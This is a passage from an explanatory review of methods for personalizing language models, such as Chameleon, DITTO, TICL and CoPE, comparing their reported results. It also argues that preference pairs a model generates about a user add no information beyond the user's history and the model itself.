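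| Mistral, tweet ROUGE-1 | 0.354 | 0.183 | 0.362 | 0.381 | 0.377 | 85% |
| Mistral, tweet ROUGE-L | 0.295 | 0.144 | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.331 | 92% |
| Flan-T5, tag accuracy | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.333 | 0.420 | 0.390 | 84% |
| Flan-T5, tag F1 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.304 | 95% |
| Flan-T5, rating MAE | 0.456 | 0.798 | 0.427 | 0.400 | 0.413 | 77% |
| Flan-T5, rating RMSE | 0.818 | 1.439 | 0.786 | 0.714 | 0.839 | None |
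| Flan-T5, tweet ROUGE-1 | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.376 | 0.429 | 0.420 | 91% |
| Flan-T5, tweet ROUGE-L | 0.292 | 0.196 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.373 | 87% |

For users with history, Chameleon came first on all twelve measures. Its largest gain was in Mistral's tagging accuracy, which doubled from 19.8% to 39.6%. The average error in Mistral's ratings fell by 0.09 stars. The abstract reports a 40% average improvement, but the individual gains vary widely. Measured against the unedited models alone, they range from 8% for Mistral's ROUGE-1 score to 100% for its tagging accuracy.

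The tweet results depend heavily on the starting point. In Salemi and colleagues' test, Flan-T5 scored 0.448 on ROUGE-1 with the user's history and no editing. In Chameleon's experiment, it scored 0.333 before editing and 0.429 after. The prompts and test users may differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but some of this gain may have just made up for a prompt that suited the model badly.

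Zhang and colleagues also tried each half of the edit alone, using Mistral:

| Edit | Tag accuracy | Tag F1 | Rating MAE | Rating RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.236 | 0.497 | 0.944 |
| Strengthen the personal direction | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.484 | 0.900 |
| Remove the non-personal direction | 0.346 | 0.268 | 0.494 | 1.005 |
| Both | 0.396 | 0.349 | 0.407 | 0.815 |

On tagging accuracy, either half of the edit alone achieved at least three quarters of the full gain, so their effects largely overlap. The gain from the removal step is surprising, because that step adds nothing personal. On ratings, each half did little alone, and removal alone made the RMSE worse, yet together they produced a clear improvement. No obvious mechanism explains both patterns. Zhang and colleagues averaged their main results over several random groups of users but do not report how much the results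 varied between groups, so it is hard to tell how many of these differences are due to chance. They also report no control in which the edit uses a random direction.

A further experiment compared Chameleon, DPO and ALOE when each had roughly the same amount of time, from 10 to 40 minutes. DPO processed 40% of the film-tagging data in the shortest run and all of it in the longest, while ALOE processed between 7% and 55%. Chameleon's gains were stable, and the other two methods performed poorly. This supports the narrower claim that editing works quickly. It is weaker evidence about which method would do best with more time, because DPO made only one pass over the data. The published settings also omit β and the source of DPO's preference pairs.

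### How little history is enough

The introduction to *Personalize Your LLM* describes starting from a small amount of history, "sometimes as little as a single sample", but none of the reported experiments tests a single sample. The main experiments use up to ten items per user, and the one on history length compares 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. With the shortest histories, Chameleon improved the model only slightly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of drawing accurate insights from so little. With only one item, such as a satire that the film-tagger labelled "dark comedy", the model cannot tell whether the tag reflects a general habit, a taste or just that film.

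Long histories also reduced the gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional items may be outdated or irrelevant. Another possible explanation is that the selection rule first takes the items that lie furthest along a user's main directions, so each further item is less distinctive. Longer prompts may also have distracted the models, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

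The method also used more data than the amount per user suggests. In the general setup, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 users at random, generated pairs for each, and combined all the pairs to find one set of directions. At ten items per user, those directions are based on up to 1,000 items of history.

### Whether the gain belongs to the individual

Zhang and colleagues tried groups of 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 users on film tagging and product rating, with the same amount of data per user. Performance improved as the group grew, and a group of one did worst. They present this as an advantage, and it is more efficient, but it also suggests that the edit may not capture what is particular to each user. If it did, it should work best with that user's own pairs, which make up only about 1% of the data in a group of 100. Everyone in a group gets the same edit, so any remaining differences between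 users have to come from the history in their prompts.

The results for new users support the same conclusion. The directions used for new users contain no information about them, yet new users kept between 61% and 95% of the gain on ten of the twelve measures. Tagging accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower for new users than for users with history with Mistral, and 3.0 points lower with Flan-T5, compared with total gains of 19.8 and 18.2 points. ALOE did much worse on new users. With Flan-T5, it tagged only 10.9% of their films correctly, while the unedited model tagged 23.8% correctly for users with history.

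These percentages are approximate because Zhang and colleagues do not report results from the unedited model for new users. The share of the gain kept is therefore calculated using the baseline for users with history, and the paper does not show that the two groups were equally easy to predict. The baseline prompts also included each user's history. If the prompts for new users did not, the table understates how well the shared edit worked.

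The exception is the RMSE of product ratings, where new users kept about a third of the gain with Mistral and did worse than the borrowed baseline with Flan-T5. Since RMSE is sensitive to large errors, a user's own data may help most with reviewers whose stars don't match their words, such as someone who writes glowing reviews and gives three stars. The group of new users may also have happened to include more such people.

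If most of the gain is not individual, the models may have adapted to the task, becoming better at producing what scores well on the benchmark, whoever the user is. In film tagging, this could mean choosing one of the 15 permitted tags more often, and in tweet paraphrasing it could mean changing fewer words. Task adaptation would explain why removing a supposedly non-personal direction raised tagging accuracy so much. It also fits with the fact that SVD picks out what the personal texts have in common.

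Or the gain could come from preferences and habits that many users share. People who tag films may often choose "based on a book" where an unedited model would choose "fantasy". A direction that captured this habit would help almost everyone, including new users. AlignEZ's theorem predicts that a larger group would make the direction less noisy, because it supplies more pairs, as long as the signal is common to the group. If so, Chameleon is learning about users in general rather than about each individual user.

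Task adaptation seems the better explanation for tweets, because ROUGE scores are higher when the original words are kept and the unedited models started from low scores. For film tags, it is harder to tell whether the edit learned the task or a preference the users share. One could count how many of the corrected answers had been invalid tags, since a high count would indicate task adaptation. Another test would be to form groups of users with opposite habits and apply one group's edit to the other. The edit should still help if it learned the task, but make results worse if it learned a shared preference.

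*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that both shared and individual components exist. It measured how a model's activations change when a query includes relevant information about the user, and averaged the change for each user. The averages all shifted in a common direction, but spread out around it. On tweet paraphrasing, three dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation, but it took 32 to reach 90% and 177 to reach 95%. A single personal direction like Chameleon's could capture much of the common shift but very little of the spread. Part of the common shift may be unrelated to preferences, since adding any text to a query changes the activations.

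*PerFit* then trains small edits in two stages, one for all users together and one for each user. The base model was Llama 2 7B, apparently the pretrained-only version, and the training used real tags and texts from the users' histories instead of self-generated pairs. On film tagging, accuracy was 46.6% with the shared stage alone and 63.0% with both stages. On tweet paraphrasing, the shared stage raised ROUGE-1 from 0.126 to 0.493, and the individual stage added only 0.032.

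Individual tagging habits therefore exist, and a model can learn them, but Liu and colleagues tested only about 100 users, those with the longest histories. Their shared stage alone scored higher than Chameleon did with either of its models. This shows that accuracy of around 40% on this task can easily come from an adaptation that isn't specific to any user, though it doesn't directly prove anything about Chameleon, because the experiments used different base models and users.

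Other methods try to isolate what is specific to the user by changing what they subtract. *SteerX* (2025) describes a "style vector" as the average difference in activations between a user's real responses and responses that ignore the user. This subtraction cancels much of the content but can leave whatever distinguishes people's writing from a model's. *Fints* (2025) compares a query paired with the user's own history to the same query paired with other users' histories. Both versions contain the task and examples of human behaviour, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel these and leave what sets this user apart. A plain average of activations over users' histories cancels nothing, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) includes it only as a baseline. Chameleon's personal direction is closer to that average than to either contrast.

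### Writing preferences into the weights

Later work has also borrowed from model editing, which corrects a single fact in a model by changing a small part of its weights. Unlike representation editing, model editing changes the model permanently and needs no intervention while the model runs. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, treat a preference like a fact. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "the capital of France is Paris", and an edit replaces the object. Similarly, an edit can make "peanut-free" the model's answer about restaurants for a user with a peanut allergy.

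They tested several editing methods on instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3 8B, using preferences from invented personas. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four kinds of question about each preference. For someone whose favourite food is ice cream, a direct question is "What's my food preference?" and an implicit one is "What should I have for dessert tonight?" ROME, an established editing method, did well on direct questions but often failed on rephrased and implicit ones. They therefore edited in clusters of near-synonyms, so that a preference for cycling also covered "biking" and questions about a "pastime". Clusters of three gave most of the improvement.

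Editing had the clearest advantage in longer conversations. The researchers inserted up to ten turns of unrelated chat before asking a question to which the preference applied. When the prompt stated the preference only at the beginning, the models acknowledged it less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. The edited models kept acknowledging it at a high rate without any reminder. Editing hardly changed the models' general abilities. Llama 3 8B answered 62.0% of a set of maths problems correctly before editing and 61.5% after edits with ROME.

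This comparison favours editing in some respects. It omits the obvious remedy for forgetting, a method that looks up the preference and repeats it when needed. The judge gave credit for any sign that the model was aware of the preference, whether or not the recommendation was good. The tests of side effects covered general knowledge and reasoning, but they did not check whether an edited model brings up a preference where it is irrelevant. Above all, the method started from preferences that the personas stated outright, so the results show that a model can retain a correct preference but leave open whether it could have inferred that preference from a history.

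Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PERSONAEDIT*, edited a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 30 participants in a long-running American opinion survey, using 200 of that person's answers. To choose the answers, they grouped questions that produced similar activations and took the questions closest to the centre of each group. They then tested each model on that person's answers to other questions, usually more than 700.

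| Information about the respondent in the prompt | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 44.7% |
| Demographics and three similar answers | 44.6% | 47.0% |

Editing the model improved accuracy for all 30 respondents when the prompt contained nothing about them. But adding demographics and three relevant answers to an unedited model's prompt worked equally well, and combining the two added only 2.4 points. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, reached 51.5% with the same information in the prompt and no editing. Fewer edits achieved less, with accuracy at 38.2% for 20 answers, though going from 120 to 200 answers added just one or two points.

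In a separate test with ten respondents, Huang, Chen and Yen edited the model with 120 answers on a single topic. Accuracy rose by 49.6 points on those same questions but by an average of only 1.6 points on other questions about the topic, where three respondents improved and four got worse. On unrelated topics it rose by 3.5 points, and nine of the ten improved. If the edits had mainly taught the model a person's views, accuracy on new questions should have risen more within the topic than outside it. The gain on unrelated topics looks more like a change in how the model answers surveys, such as giving one of the listed options in the expected wording. It could also reflect a respondent's habit across topics, such as avoiding extreme answers. Editing a model with one respondent's answers and testing it on another's would help to distinguish these explanations.

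The edits also look more effective when measured by accuracy than by distance. On questions whose options form a scale, such as "not at all" to "a great deal", editing raised accuracy from 35.5% to 43.0%. But the average distance between the model's answer and the respondent's, weighted equally across the options, fell only from 1.073 to 1.067 steps. The edited model was exactly right more often, so its wrong answers must have been further off on average.

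Editing the model improved its predictions by 12.1 points for the respondents it had initially predicted worst, and by 10.5 points for those it had predicted best. Predictions also tended to improve more for people who answered similar questions consistently, though on the test questions this correlation was only 0.30 and could be due to chance.

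## Preference pairs built on the user's own writing

Preference pairs can also use text from the user's history as the preferred response, so the model writes only the rejected one. In Chameleon, the model writes both, and a false insight about the user can reverse the label. Pairs built on the user's own writing don't rely on a summary of the user, but their labels are correct only if people prefer what they wrote to what the model would have written in its place.

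### How DITTO turns seven texts into a training set

DITTO starts from fewer than ten texts by one person, each paired with the request it answers, such as "Write an email informing students that there will be no seminar next week". Shaikh and colleagues call these texts demonstrations. A user can write them from scratch, take them from old conversations or produce them by correcting a model's draft. In the main tests, each author supplied seven, and the base model was the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

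DITTO first applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the demonstrations, which makes each word the user wrote more probable. This step ends early because a model can easily memorize seven texts. The model then answers each of the seven requests ten times, and DPO trains it to prefer the user's texts to these 70 responses. After ten training steps, the model answers the requests again in a style somewhat closer to the user's, and training continues with the new responses added. Forty steps on batches of about 24 pairs amount to roughly 960 comparisons.

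The pairs come from a ranking that places the user above the latest version of the model and each version above the ones before it:

user's texts ≥ latest model ≥ previous model ≥ … ≥ first fine-tuned model

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Share of each batch | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | Latest model's | 70% | The user's writing suits the user better, on average |
| User's text | An earlier model's | 20% | The same, for every earlier version |
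| A later model's | An earlier model's | 10% | Each round of training improves the model |

If the user's texts were compared only with the latest responses, training could overfit to the differences between those two sets. Comparisons with earlier responses make this less likely. Comparing responses from two versions of the model also adds preferred examples beyond the same seven texts. The reference model in the DPO loss stays fixed throughout, apparently at the version from the end of the supervised step.

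The theory behind DITTO treats the user as an expert whose writing earns the highest possible average reward, as judged by that same user. This makes the assumption that users prefer their own texts to the model's true by definition, but only on average. Suppose a user's rewards average 2 for their own emails and 1 for the model's, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The user would then prefer the model's email in about 24% of pairs, and those pairs would be labeled wrongly. If training succeeds and the averages become equal, half the labels are wrong, so the labels get worse as the model improves. Shaikh and colleagues saw results decline after more than six rounds and attribute this to overfitting, but wrong labels may have contributed.

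Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of the model may not be better than an earlier one, but say their models tended to improve in practice. However, in one of their tests, two rounds gave slightly worse results than one, so comparisons between those two versions would, on average, have ranked the worse response higher. The damage is probably small, because pairs comparing two versions of the model make up only a tenth of each batch. Leaving them out lowered DITTO's win rate on student writing from 70.1% to 68.1%, while leaving out pairs comparing the user's writing with earlier models' responses lowered it to 63.6%. The win rate fell further, to 57.3%, when the model wrote all its responses at the start, and to 45.8% when the reference model changed every round.

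### What DITTO achieved in 2024

The benchmarks cover 20 authors: ten students writing emails and essays on controversial topics, and ten journalists writing news. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a real text by the author and chose the one that resembled it more. In a user study, 16 people each supplied four emails, two for each of two requests, and then chose between responses to two new requests without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

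| Method | Student writing | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN (self-play) | 51.6% | 62.1% | Not tested |
| Mistral, user's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4, user's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | Not tested | Not tested | 46.9% |
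| GPT-4, request only | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

SPIN also trains a model to prefer human texts to its own, but it is intended for thousands of examples and updates the reference model every round. Averaged over the two benchmarks, DITTO beat supervised fine-tuning by 12 points, SPIN by 20, prompting Mistral with the user's texts by 33, and prompting GPT-4 with them by 18. Its lead over GPT-4 on student writing was not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also a fallible judge of style. It correctly told a student's text from another student's text on the same topic 82% of the time.

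The user study is better evidence about preferences because participants chose what they liked rather than what resembled their writing. DITTO led supervised fine-tuning by 13 points and GPT-4 with examples by 17. But the group was small and included many PhD students, and all the requests were for emails.

In the trial where one author labelled pairs of responses, 500 labels were not enough to match DITTO with four texts. Much of DITTO's benefit appears with even fewer texts. On student writing, its win rate was 12% higher in relative terms with three texts than with one, and 15% higher with seven.

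The adapted models lost some of their general abilities. With one author's adapter, the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 31% to 13%. Some adapted models refused to write programs and replied that they didn't know how, as a student might. Shaikh and colleagues restored the original score by asking the unadapted model, before each task, whether to switch the adapter on.

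One possible cause is that the user's texts are improbable under the original model, so training has to change the model a lot. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in using DPO to teach a small model to refuse unsafe requests. Preferred refusals written by people were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Using refusals that the model had written itself, under a suitable prompt, avoided both effects. This finding poses a problem for personalization, because a user's text is most informative where it differs from what the model would have written.

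### The same idea without training

DITTO's results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and stronger models have since outperformed it on its own benchmarks. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still presents DITTO as an option for users with fewer than ten samples.

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) moves the comparisons from training into the prompt. Its method, TICL, has the model answer one of the user's old requests, compare the result with what the user wrote and explain how the styles differ. TICL then adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid. With Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL beat DITTO in 79.5% of comparisons on student writing and 91.5% on news. With GPT-4o, it won 53.0% and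 82.5%.

Most of that lead came from the stronger models. With only the user's texts in its prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74.0% and 86.5% of comparisons. TICL worked poorly with small models such as Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the bad examples, so DITTO's approach may still make sense for them. When GPT-4o compared DITTO's output with what the writers had written themselves, DITTO won 25% of the time on student writing and 10% on news, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. TICL with Claude reached 54.5% and 57.0%, although Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included some of the news articles.

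TICL also measures what the rejected responses contribute, which few papers do. Rejected texts added little without explanations. On student writing, Claude won 43.5% of comparisons with the real authors when it was given only their texts, 46.0% when it was also given its own failed attempts, and 54.5% when it was given the explanations too. GPT-4o's win rate rose similarly, from 21.0% to 23.5% and then 31.0%.

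It also mattered which model had produced the failed attempts. When GPT-4o received the finished prompt that Claude had built for the same author, its win rate fell to 18.3%, lower than with no failed attempts. Cho and colleagues infer that models learn better from their own mistakes. This supports having the model being adapted write the rejected responses, at least when they go into a prompt.

### CoPE and the least personal response

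DITTO treats every response from the model as rejected, whereas CoPE, the method in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), chooses among the responses. CoPE is for users with long histories and begins with two rounds of supervised training. The first adapts the model to the task, such as headline writing, using other people's texts. The second trains a separate adapter for each user on that user's own texts.

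The two resulting models give CoPE a way to score text. If the user's adapter makes a word much more probable than it was under the task model, the word is probably typical of the user. The score for each word is

r = log( p_user / p_task^α )

With α = 1, this score is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. To choose the rejected response, CoPE has the task model answer one of the user's old requests three times, adds up the scores of the words in each answer, and takes the answer with the lowest total. The preferred response is the text the user wrote, and DPO trains the user's adapter on the pair. The choice of rejected response is a self-judgement, because the score comes from the model's own probabilities.

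Take a user who often ends emails with "Cheers", and treat each sign-off as a single word:

| Sign-off | Task model | User's model | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 | −0.31 |
| Best regards | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.36 | −0.84 |
| Sincerely | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 | Excluded |

If the three answers differed only in their sign-offs, CoPE would reject the one with "Sincerely". It also uses the score, with a smaller α, to pick each word of a new text. The user's model alone would write "Best regards", the most likely option, but CoPE writes "Cheers" because the user's texts raised its probability the most. CoPE considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability, which excludes "Sincerely". This cutoff keeps out odd words that score well only because the task model almost never uses them.

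Bu and colleagues tested CoPE with an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on five writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, using the 100 users with the longest histories. These histories averaged about 260 to 1,300 items, depending on the task, so CoPE had far more to learn from than DITTO did. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Task | Base model | Task model | User's adapter | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
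| Paper abstracts | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Headlines | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.324 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

CoPE scored highest on all five tasks, on average 10.6% above the task model and 5.7% above the user's adapter alone. Most of the improvement on headlines and titles came from adapting the model to the task with other people's texts. Training for the individual user mattered more for longer texts, where a writer has more choices to make.

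Only part of CoPE's gain comes from the preference pairs. On abstracts, training on the pairs raised ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.230, choosing words by score without the pairs raised it to 0.232, and doing both raised it to 0.239. On headlines, the pairs added 0.001. Bu and colleagues did not compare picking the lowest-scoring response with picking a random one, so their results don't show whether picking the lowest-scoring one helps.

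### Which rejected responses help

In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both choices using Llama 2 7B and 50 users with long histories, and found that they often did harm. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores after DPO on pairs with the user's text preferred over a random response and on pairs chosen by CoPE's rule.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
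|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all users together | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| Supervised, one adapter per user | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text against a random response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, CoPE's selection rule | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DPO, Jin and colleagues' selection rule | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

This test of CoPE was only partial because it left out the separate adapters and the word-by-word scoring. In a further test with an adapter for each user, CoPE's rule did better on abstracts and headlines but still scored below supervised training alone on all three tasks.

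The DPO loss allows such a failure because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If the user's text becomes half as probable while the rejected response becomes a tenth as probable, the loss falls. The lost probability goes to texts that neither the user nor the model had written. The published examples fit this explanation. One abstract from the model trained against random responses strings technical terms together with little meaning.

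Training settings probably explain much of the conflict with Bu and colleagues' results. Jin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Bu and colleagues did, and trained for five passes over the data instead of one or two. DITTO used a lower learning rate than either and trained for only 40 steps. Pairs built on the user's own writing may work well only under light training.

Jin and colleagues blame the choice of pairs. A response with very low probability is so easy to tell from the user's text that the model learns little from rejecting it, and a score based on probabilities may not track what the user values. They therefore ask how far a single DPO step on a given pair would raise the average quality, q, of the model's responses. If the two responses pull the model's weights in unrelated directions and with similar force, the improvement is roughly proportional to

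σ(−z) · ( q(preferred) − q(rejected) )

where z is the current gap between their implicit rewards. A useful pair thus has a large difference in quality and an order that the model has not yet learned. Suppose one pair has ROUGE scores of 0.40 and 0.20, but the model already strongly favours the better response, with z = 3. Its value is 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.01. Another pair has scores of 0.35 and 0.25, and the model favours the worse response, with z = −1. Its value is 0.73 × 0.10, or about 0.07, so the smaller difference in quality makes the more useful pair.

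To apply the rule, the model writes ten responses to one of the user's old requests, and ROUGE measures how closely each resembles what the user wrote. The pair with the highest value goes into training. The user's text is now the standard for judging the pair rather than one of its responses. Because the model wrote both responses, it already gives them fairly high probability, which may be why this training did not damage the model. This may also explain why generating new responses in every round brought no clear benefit here, though it was essential to DITTO.

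The improvement in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the rule selects pairs by ROUGE, the same metric used in the test. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate how well generated abstracts matched the originals in content, structure and style. Their method averaged 8.4 out of 10 and supervised training 6.6, but they rated only five abstracts, and most of the difference came from one where the supervised model had missed the topic.

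They also tried other people's book reviews as the rejected responses. This raised ROUGE-1 from 0.332 to 0.360 when the user's review was the preferred response. If the rejected text comes from a model, the easiest thing to learn is how human writing differs from machine writing. Using another person's text removes that difference, so the model has to rely more on what sets this user apart. Their own selection rule, however, did slightly better with responses from the model. A model running privately for one user would also not have access to other people's texts.

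### When the user prefers the rejected response

People do not always prefer their own writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their own paragraph, and the person could edit it. In 63% of 4,503 cases, people preferred the AI's paragraph for communicating their opinion. They preferred their own in 16% and had no strict preference in the rest. If DITTO had used these paragraphs as preference pairs, labeling the person's own as preferred, the label would have been wrong about four times as often as it was right.

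DITTO's pairs are probably better than that. Its rejected responses come from a much weaker model that is given only the request, whereas the AI models in this study had some information about each person's views. Writing a political argument for strangers is also a different task from writing an email to a friend. But as assistants improve, it becomes less safe to assume that users prefer their own writing.

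As a partial safeguard, TICL has the model check whether each failed attempt is as good as the user's text before adding it to the prompt, and discard it if so. This catches some false labels but brings back self-judgement, which pairs built on the user's writing had mostly avoided. Some users have good reasons to want the response that a dataset marks as rejected, so *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) infers a description of the person each response would suit and trains the model with these descriptions in the prompt. Models trained with ordinary DPO could tailor their answers somewhat to people who would want the preferred response, but not to people who would want the rejected one.

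### Writing one way and wanting another

A user's texts show how they write, which may differ from what they want. Habit, haste, limited skill and an employer's expectations shape what people write, along with their preferences. The prompts in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) nevertheless state the usual assumption that a set of underlying preferences explains why the user writes as they do.

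Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study wanted to keep some features of their writing and lose others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated AI making their writing clearer at 81 and AI making their political views seem more extreme at 35. Their own paragraphs were therefore a good guide to the opinions they wanted to express, but not to the prose they wanted. A preference pair cannot separate opinions from prose because its label applies to the whole text. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues used reward models to pick AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's position. This reduced the distortion, but people accepted the AI's text less often.

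Shaikh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DITTO can produce text with a higher reward than the demonstrations. This can happen only if the demonstrations fall short of what the user would most like, but DITTO's comparisons are built on the assumption that the user's writing is, on average, the best there is. The proof is therefore of little use to someone who regularly writes in a way they dislike, because every comparison with their texts favours the style they want to stop using.

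People's sense of their own style can also differ from what measurements show. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's style, but they remained more similar to AI writing than to the person's unaided writing. The participants still felt that the edited texts represented them. Many of the demonstrations in DITTO's user study were edited GPT-4 drafts, so some of the style the models learned may have been GPT-4's rather than the user's. If so, and if the users were happy with it, the models would have imitated them less accurately but still met their preferences.

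The value of imitating the user's writing depends on the task. Users often want an email that goes out under their name to sound like them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that suggestions in a writer's own style increased their sense of owning the text and raised the share of AI text they used by about five percentage points. The case for imitation is much weaker when the user asks a question. Someone who writes long, rambling emails may still want short answers, and their sent folder contains no examples of those.

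### A history with one kind of text

If a user's history contains only one kind of text, the model can't tell the user's habits from the conventions of that kind. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which trained adapters on one researcher's publications, acknowledges that the adapters also picked up the influence of co-authors, reviewers, journals, the field and the period. DPO does not remove these influences. If every demonstration is an academic paper and the model's responses are less formal, the model learns formality as a trait of the user.

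The tests of DITTO mostly avoid this problem. Their requests varied in topic, from a film recommendation to a recipe, but the new requests usually called for the same kind of text as the demonstrations. DITTO's advantage over prompting was also larger when an author's demonstrations were more alike (a correlation of 0.42), which suggests that it works best with a narrow history. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) measures how much personalization worsens when an adapter is moved to a new domain. Its method reduced this loss more than the alternatives tested, but did not eliminate it.

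Shaikh and colleagues suggest sorting a user's texts by style and training a separate adapter for each group. Three demonstrations gave most of the benefit of seven, so splitting a small history in two might do little harm. The model would then have to choose the right adapter for each request. That was easy when the choice was between essays and programming, but requests for an email to a manager and an email to a friend may begin with almost the same words. And if the history the model can read contains no messages to friends, sorting it won't teach the model how the user writes to them.

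## What self-generated pairs can add about a user

Even if a history contains no messages to friends, the model can write a thousand preference pairs about such messages. Those pairs would express the model's guess about how this user writes to friends, with nothing to correct the guess. The same problem affects any pairs that a model generates about a user:

1. The model produces the pairs from the user history and from what it already knows.
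2. Producing them adds no information about the user beyond what the history and the model already hold.
3. So if the model misreads the user, further pairs repeat the error.

### Why more pairs are not more evidence

The claim that producing pairs adds no information rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Imagine somebody who has the user's history, a copy of the model and a source of random numbers. They could produce the pairs themselves, so seeing the pairs would tell them nothing new about the user. If U stands for the user's preferences, H for the history, M for the model and P for the pairs, then

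I(U; P) ≤ I(U; H, M)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of all users tag bleak satires "dark comedy" and the other half "comedy". Before anyone reads the history, the uncertainty about a user's tag is one bit. An insight that names the right tag 70% of the time removes only 0.12 bits of it. If a thousand pairs rely on that insight alone, together they still hold at most 0.12 bits about the tag. Chameleon's prompts also include part of the history, so its pairs can hold more than the insight does, but not more than the history and the model.

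In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply the theorem to training on automatically generated data. They point out that random sampling gives a model more varied responses but no information about which are right. New information must come from an outside signal, such as a test that runs a generated program. For personalization, the clearest outside signal would be the user's verdict on a response.

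Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chameleon's success largely depends on "how accurately and comprehensively user preferences are captured by the base LLM". Chameleon's small gains with short histories fit the argument. Its performance declines with long histories, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because extra items can make the information in a history harder to use but can't remove it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that harmful or biased items in a history could lead the model to produce toxic responses.

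### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 15 friends of the film-tagger independently guess how the user would tag a bleak satire, and each is right with probability 0.7. The majority is then right about 95% of the time, because it is wrong only if at least eight friends make the same mistake.

Now suppose the model draws one insight, also right with probability 0.7, and writes a thousand pairs that follow it. All the pairs favour "dark comedy" if the insight is right and "comedy" if it is wrong. The majority of the pairs is therefore right 70% of the time, as often as the insight. Since the pairs agree in both cases, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

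Most real sets of pairs probably fall between these extremes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent labels that n correlated labels are worth when one averages them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two labels. If ρ = 1, a thousand labels are only as informative as one. If ρ = 0.1, they are about as informative as ten independent labels, and generating a million more would barely change that.

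Li and colleagues report two experiences that illustrate the difference. In one, they used a language model to judge whether responses met a list of requirements. The model scored 1,000 responses 16 times each, and only 24% of the responses received the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Training on its verdicts still worked well, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out.

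In the other, they trained a judge to recognize correct solutions in maths, code and logic, but all the correct examples came from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another. The correct examples were longer and written in a different style. The judge learned to recognize length and style, so its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. Accuracy began to rise again once they balanced the sources.

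Chameleon's pairs carry a similar risk, because the preferred answer always comes from the personal prompt. Pooling pairs across users can cancel misreadings that differ from user to user, but it also tends to cancel what is distinctive about each user.

### Drawing out what the model already knows

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that synthetic data improve models even though the data-processing inequality appears to leave no value in such data. The paper also cites AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies by playing games against itself. The inequality counts all the information present, including whatever would take an enormous amount of computation to extract. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, for example, but nobody can identify those positions just by reading the rules. Training can therefore make information usable without adding any.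 However, AlphaZero's training could use the rules to determine who had won each game, while personalization has no such rule for determining whether a user would prefer "dark comedy".

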